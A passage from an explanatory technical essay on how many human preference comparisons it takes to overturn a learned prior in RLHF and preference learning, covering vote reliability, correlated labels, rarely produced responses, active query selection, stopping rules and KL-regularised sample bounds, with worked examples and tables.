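comparisons. The short-answers chatbot starts at odds of 99 to 1, or 4.60 in log-odds. If users vote for the length they want 75% of the time, then p = 0.75, q = 0.25 and the divergence is 0.55, so n is 8.4. For the chatbot to become as sure of long answers as it was of short ones, the log-odds have to move twice as far, which takes 17 comparisons.

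| Reliability of each vote | From 99 to 1 against to even odds | From 99 to 1 against to 99 to 1 in favour | From a million to 1 against to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 230 | 460 | 690 |
| 60% | 57 | 113 | 170 |
| 75% | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The number of comparisons needed depends much more on the reliability of the votes than on the strength of the prior. Raising the prior odds from 99 to a million triples the number, while lowering reliability from 75% to 55% multiplies it by 27. When reliability is close to 50%, halving its distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

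These are averages, and a particular user may be unlucky. A user who wants long answers and votes for them 75% of the time has a 60% chance of getting them after nine comparisons. After 23 comparisons, the chance is 96%.

The formula also assumes the designer knows how reliable the votes are. If users are right 75% of the time but the designer assumes 60%, each vote adds only 0.20 on average, and reaching even odds takes 23 comparisons instead of 8. If the designer assumes 75% when the truth is 60%, reaching even odds takes 21 comparisons instead of 57, but users' errors will also overturn correct priors more often.

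The same arithmetic applies when developers ask people which of two models they prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, shows that the total KL divergence accumulated over all the judgments determines whether a test can detect a preference. For a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the rule of thumb is

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A win rate of 55% takes about 1,050 judgments. This is more than the 230 in the table because the test has to distinguish 55% from 50%, whereas the chatbot has to distinguish 55% from 45%.

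Small margins are common. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, 17.6% had win rates within 10 points of 50%. On a similar site for code, the share was 41%. Lee warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. Similarly, when 500 comparisons fail to change a model, a developer should be careful about blaming the prior, since 500 weak comparisons may contain too little evidence.

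### Reserving some probability for alternatives

If votes are right 75% of the time, a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million catches up after about 25 comparisons, but one with a prior of zero never does. This is a strong reason to give every plausible alternative at least a little probability.

The robot that carried cups past a woman had no weight for distance, so it attributed her choices to the height of the cup. Suppose its designer had given a 1% probability to a second model, in which she picks the farther movement 90% of the time. Her real choices diverge by 0.25 per comparison from the best model based on height alone, so the distance model would become as probable as the height model after about 19 comparisons. With a starting probability of one in a million, it would take about 56. Both counts would be somewhat higher if the robot also had to estimate how much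 she cares about distance.

One drawback of reserving probability for alternatives is that mistaken votes can overturn a correct prior. Suppose the prior favours short answers by 99 to 1, the user does want short answers, and one vote in four is wrong. The user gets long answers only if votes for them at some point lead by five, and the chance of this ever happening is 1 in 243. If the designer had reserved 10% for long answers, a lead of three would be enough, and the chance would be 1 in 27. In general, if the favoured hypothesis is correct and the designer has reserved 1% for alternatives, the chance that the alternatives ever match its probability is at most 1 in 99, however many of them share that 1%.

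When the reserve is split among many alternatives, a true one needs more comparisons to catch up with the favoured hypothesis, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. If a million alternatives share 1% equally, each starts with a probability of one in 100 million, and a true one draws level after about 34 comparisons at 75% reliability. The comparisons also have to distinguish the true alternative from the others, which can take many more.

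Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured both sides of this trade-off in simulations of assistive robots such as exoskeletons. Leaving out an outcome that simulated users cared about sharply increased the error in predicting their preferences. Adding irrelevant outcomes forced the learner to spread a fixed number of comparisons over more possibilities, but this increased the error only modestly. They recommend keeping moderately plausible features, but not adding every available measurement. They also found that the error never fell below 10% when the reward was restricted to a weighted sum, but kept falling when the reward was more flexible.

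The main practical limit is that a designer can't give any probability to an alternative they haven't thought of. If the robot has no sensor that can locate the woman, the designer can't reserve 1% probability for her distance from the cup.

### Correlated labels

The formula treats every comparison as independent, but labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m labels and any two labels from one person have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth

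n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 labels from ten people and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the labels are worth about 92 independent ones.

If one person's labels have a correlation of ρ, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent labels, however many that person gives. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10 per person, so ten people can't supply the equivalent of more than 100 independent labels. Overturning a 99 to 1 prior at 55% reliability takes 230. Forty-four people could do it with ten labels each, or 440 in total. With 100 labels each, 25 people would be enough, but they would have to give 2,500 labels. When labels cost the same whoever gives them, asking more people is therefore better than asking the same people more questions.

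This discount applies when a system uses feedback from a few people to learn about many. A chatbot learning one user's preferences should rely on that user's votes, and the similarity among those votes is part of what it is learning.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from various models on one benchmark, VerifyBench. Correlations between the repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

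Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress or exhaustion could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer a fuller answer, but only 45% of tired ones choose it. A developer who collected a million labels from tired raters would measure the 45% very precisely and be confident of the wrong majority preference. The effect on preference labels is still a hypothesis, since most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation.

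### Responses that raters never see

People can only judge the responses that a system shows them. If a policy produces response B only 1% of the time, about one random pair in 50 contains both A and B, so getting the 8.4 useful comparisons from the first example takes about 420 pairs. If the policy produces B once in 1,000 responses, it takes about 4,200 pairs.

The prior thus outweighs the first few comparisons that contradict it and also makes such comparisons rare. *Exploratory Preference Optimization (2024)* makes a similar point about difficult proofs, which people may be able to check but a model is unlikely to produce by chance. A developer who suspects that people want B can avoid the problem by writing B, or prompting a model to write it, and pairing it with A. Bhatia and colleagues did this when they had a model write one answer on each side of an issue.

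A comparison that includes the new response can still be uninformative if the other response is too weak. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the logistic function, which is almost flat when one response is much better than the other. Suppose a good response has a reward of 6, a poor one has a reward of 0, and a new one is worth either 5 or 7. Against the poor response, the new one wins 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.9% if it is worth 7. Against the good response, the rates are 27% and 73%. If the designer's prior is 99 to 1 that the new response is worth 5 but it is really worth 7, it takes about 1,150 comparisons with the poor response to bring the odds to even, but only about 10 with the good one.

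This is a problem for methods that always take one of the two answers from the original reference policy. As the trained policy improves, its answers win nearly every time, and the comparisons no longer help it improve. Chen and colleagues instead take that answer from a recent version of the trained policy, which they update at intervals. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas in earlier guarantees it grew exponentially.

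### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A system can reduce the count by asking about pairs whose outcome it can't predict. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a standard criterion, the mutual information between the person's answer and the reward weights:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the reward were known.

Subtracting the second term removes uncertainty that comes only from the person's inconsistency. If every candidate reward rates two answers equally, the person's choice between them is very unpredictable but provides no information about which reward is true.

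Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing questions for 30 simulated users. Their simulated robot needed 958 random comparisons to reduce its prediction error to 10%, and 563 when it chose questions to maximise mutual information. A one-step lookahead method that chose questions expected to resolve the boundary between better and worse outcomes needed 413. At two minutes per comparison, that would save a real user about 18 hours compared with random questions. The advantage of mutual information disappeared as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes it did worse than random choice, probably because it selected extreme cases where the candidate rewards differed only because no data constrained them.

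The largest reported saving in feedback for language models comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 choices between responses, its system matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. The system wrote 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with 100 small networks attached to one reward model. It then asked for a judgement on the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the networks. On a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it would choose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

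Part of that saving came from updating the policy and reward model continuously during data collection. The judgements came from a large reward model, which behaves like a single consistent rater, so the experiment avoided the problems of correlated and conflicting raters. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

Writing 16 responses per prompt also helps when one kind of response is rare. If B makes up 1% of responses, a system that pairs an A with a B whenever it can would need about 56 prompts instead of 420.

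Whether the system would choose that pair depends on its prior. In the short-answers example, a vote between a short and a long answer carries 0.131 units of information if the designer considers both preferences equally likely. If the designer favours one preference at odds of 99 to 1, the vote carries only 0.005, about a 24th as much. A system that maximises information would therefore ask almost any other question first. The more confident the prior, the less often the system tests it, so a wrong prior may go uncorrected because other questions seem more informative.

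Using many networks to measure uncertainty doesn't fully solve this. In Asghari and colleagues' system, all 100 networks receive the same hidden states, so they may share the base model's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) also uses disagreement to find mistakes. It trains one language model to write answers that increase disagreement and another to write answers that reduce it. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this produced more comparisons on which the networks' average prediction was wrong. The paper cautions that networks can agree on an incorrect preference. A developer should therefore reserve some comparisons for testing assumptions about which the system shows little uncertainty. These comparisons can be chosen at random or written by someone who doubts the assumptions.

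Better selection also has limits. Lee proves that when evidence is spread thinly across all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing a fixed number of judgements among them does much better than sampling them in proportion. Lee's result is about comparing two fixed models, so it doesn't conflict with Asghari and colleagues' reduction in feedback, which comes partly from improving the policy and changing the answers that people compare.

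A developer can also get more information from each answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a person takes to choose as a sign of how strong the preference is, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Because some people are always quick, the method compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In tests with synthetic choices and response times, it matched standard Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, a useful reduction but not enough to make up for a dataset that is ten times too small.

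### Deciding when to stop

Since nobody knows in advance how strong or consistent a person's preferences are, it makes sense to decide when to stop during data collection. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. It uses a normalised measure of regret:

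regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random).

Here V_best is the value of the best possible policy under some reward, V_robot is the value of the robot's current policy, and V_random is the value of acting at random. A regret of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random.

The robot draws many reward functions from its posterior and calculates its regret under each. It then finds a bound that its regret falls below with at least 95% posterior probability, adding a margin because the number of samples is limited. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when this bound drops below a threshold the user sets. On small simulated grids, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Two older guarantees would have required between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the method and the threshold, because they relied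 on very general inequalities.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots to cross a grid and to drive. The rule stopped after they had demonstrated an action in 22% of the situations on the grid and 25% in the driving task. A simpler rule, which stops when the policy hasn't changed for three demonstrations, required 45% and 69%. In separate simulations, letting the robot choose the situations for demonstrations reduced the number of demonstrations by a further 13%.

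With a strong prior, however, the regret rule can stop far too early, because it calculates regret from the posterior. The short-answers chatbot starts with a 99% probability that the user wants short answers, so at a 95% confidence level it would stop before collecting a single vote. The simpler rule would also fail, because the chatbot's behaviour still hasn't changed after three votes for long answers. It would stop there and keep giving short ones.

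One way to avoid this is to require the same conclusion under opposing priors. Suppose the chatbot stops only when it would be at least 95% sure of the same length whether it had started with odds of 99 to 1 for short answers or for long ones. That happens when one length leads by seven votes. For users who vote correctly 75% of the time, reaching that lead takes 14 comparisons on average, and the wrong length reaches it first in about one in 2,200 cases.

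Opposing priors don't help if both omit the same feature. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person use the same features. If the robot had no weight for distance, it would become confident about height and stop collecting feedback, even if the person cared about distance. A stopping rule therefore needs a separate check that at least one allowed reward explains the feedback. The confidence estimate of Bobu and colleagues is one such check.

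### What theoretical sample bounds count

Theorists have also calculated how much data KL-regularised learning needs to bring a policy within some distance ε of the best policy under the penalty. The penalty keeps that best policy close to the reference policy, so these results are not estimates of how many comparisons it takes to learn what people want.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove one such bound for recorded comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following number of comparisons is enough:

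(6/β) × exp(2/β + 1) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε.

N is the number of candidate rewards, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. C measures how well the data cover the responses the reference policy would produce, and equals 1 if the compared responses follow that policy's distribution. The next table uses N = 1,000, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| β | Sufficient number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 10 | 200 |
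| 1 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 176,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 trillion |

The trillions are a worst-case guarantee, and practical training at β = 0.1 uses far fewer comparisons. The trend is more informative than the count itself. A stronger penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed because it leaves less to learn. Liu (2026) proves in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the reference policy's shortfall from the penalised optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/β. For any given target, a strong enough penalty means that the untrained reference policy already meets it, and learning "needs no data".

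This can happen even when the reference policy strongly favours the option most people reject. In the earlier example, 75% of people prefer B, but the reference policy's odds are 99 to 1 against it. At β = 1, the best penalised policy scores 0.020 on the training objective and the reference policy scores 0.011. An algorithm allowed an error of 0.01 could therefore return the reference policy unchanged, although its reward is 0.011 out of a possible 1.10.

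Bounds from both sides show how the count depends on the permitted error. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling (2026)* restates a lower bound from 2024, in which the number of comparisons is at least proportional to the smaller of

ln N / (β × ε) and ln N / ε².

Once ε is smaller than β, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as much data, compared with about a hundred times as much without a penalty. Liu finds the same two rates for tasks with many steps, although there the reward is already known and the samples are observations of how the environment responds. Liu also explains that the faster rate doesn't help a designer who wants the best policy without the penalty, because approximating that policy more closely requires reducing β along with ε, which brings back the slower rate.

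Wu and colleagues' bound also assumes that the true reward is one of the N candidates. If it isn't, more data lead the learner to the closest candidate, as in Berk's theorem.

### What has to change for each kind of prior

Collecting more comparisons is the main remedy for only some kinds of prior. The next table gives the most useful change for each kind and the best available figure. The figures for base models, user variables and stances come from Christian and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Bhatia and colleagues, and depend on the models and datasets used there. The other figures come from the worked examples.

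| Kind of prior | What has to change | Best available number |
|---|---|---|
| Soft belief at 99 to 1 | More comparisons, or more reliable ones | 8 comparisons to reach even odds at 75% reliability, 230 at 55% |
| Gaussian belief about a weight | More ratings, or a wider prior | 25 ratings for the writing assistant with a noise of 1, 100 with a noise of 2 |
| Missing feature, with zero probability | A wider model class | No number is enough; about 19 comparisons once the feature has a 1% prior |
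| Values inherited from a base model | More comparisons that bear on those values, or another base model | About 100,000 or more for Gemma and Llama; 106,000 did not close the gap for Qwen |
| Collapsed user variable | A training method that keeps the variable active | Up to 8 comparisons per user worked; 2 to 4 lost much of the benefit |
| Reference policy under a KL penalty | A smaller β | Below 0.24 for a 75% majority to overcome reference odds of 99 to 1 |
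| Stance from supervised fine-tuning | Comparisons between opposite stances | 9,453 under DPO moved stances much further than 61,000 standard ones |
| Preferred response that the policy rarely produces | Pairs that deliberately include it | 8 such pairs at 75% reliability, or about 420 random pairs if it appears 1% of the time |
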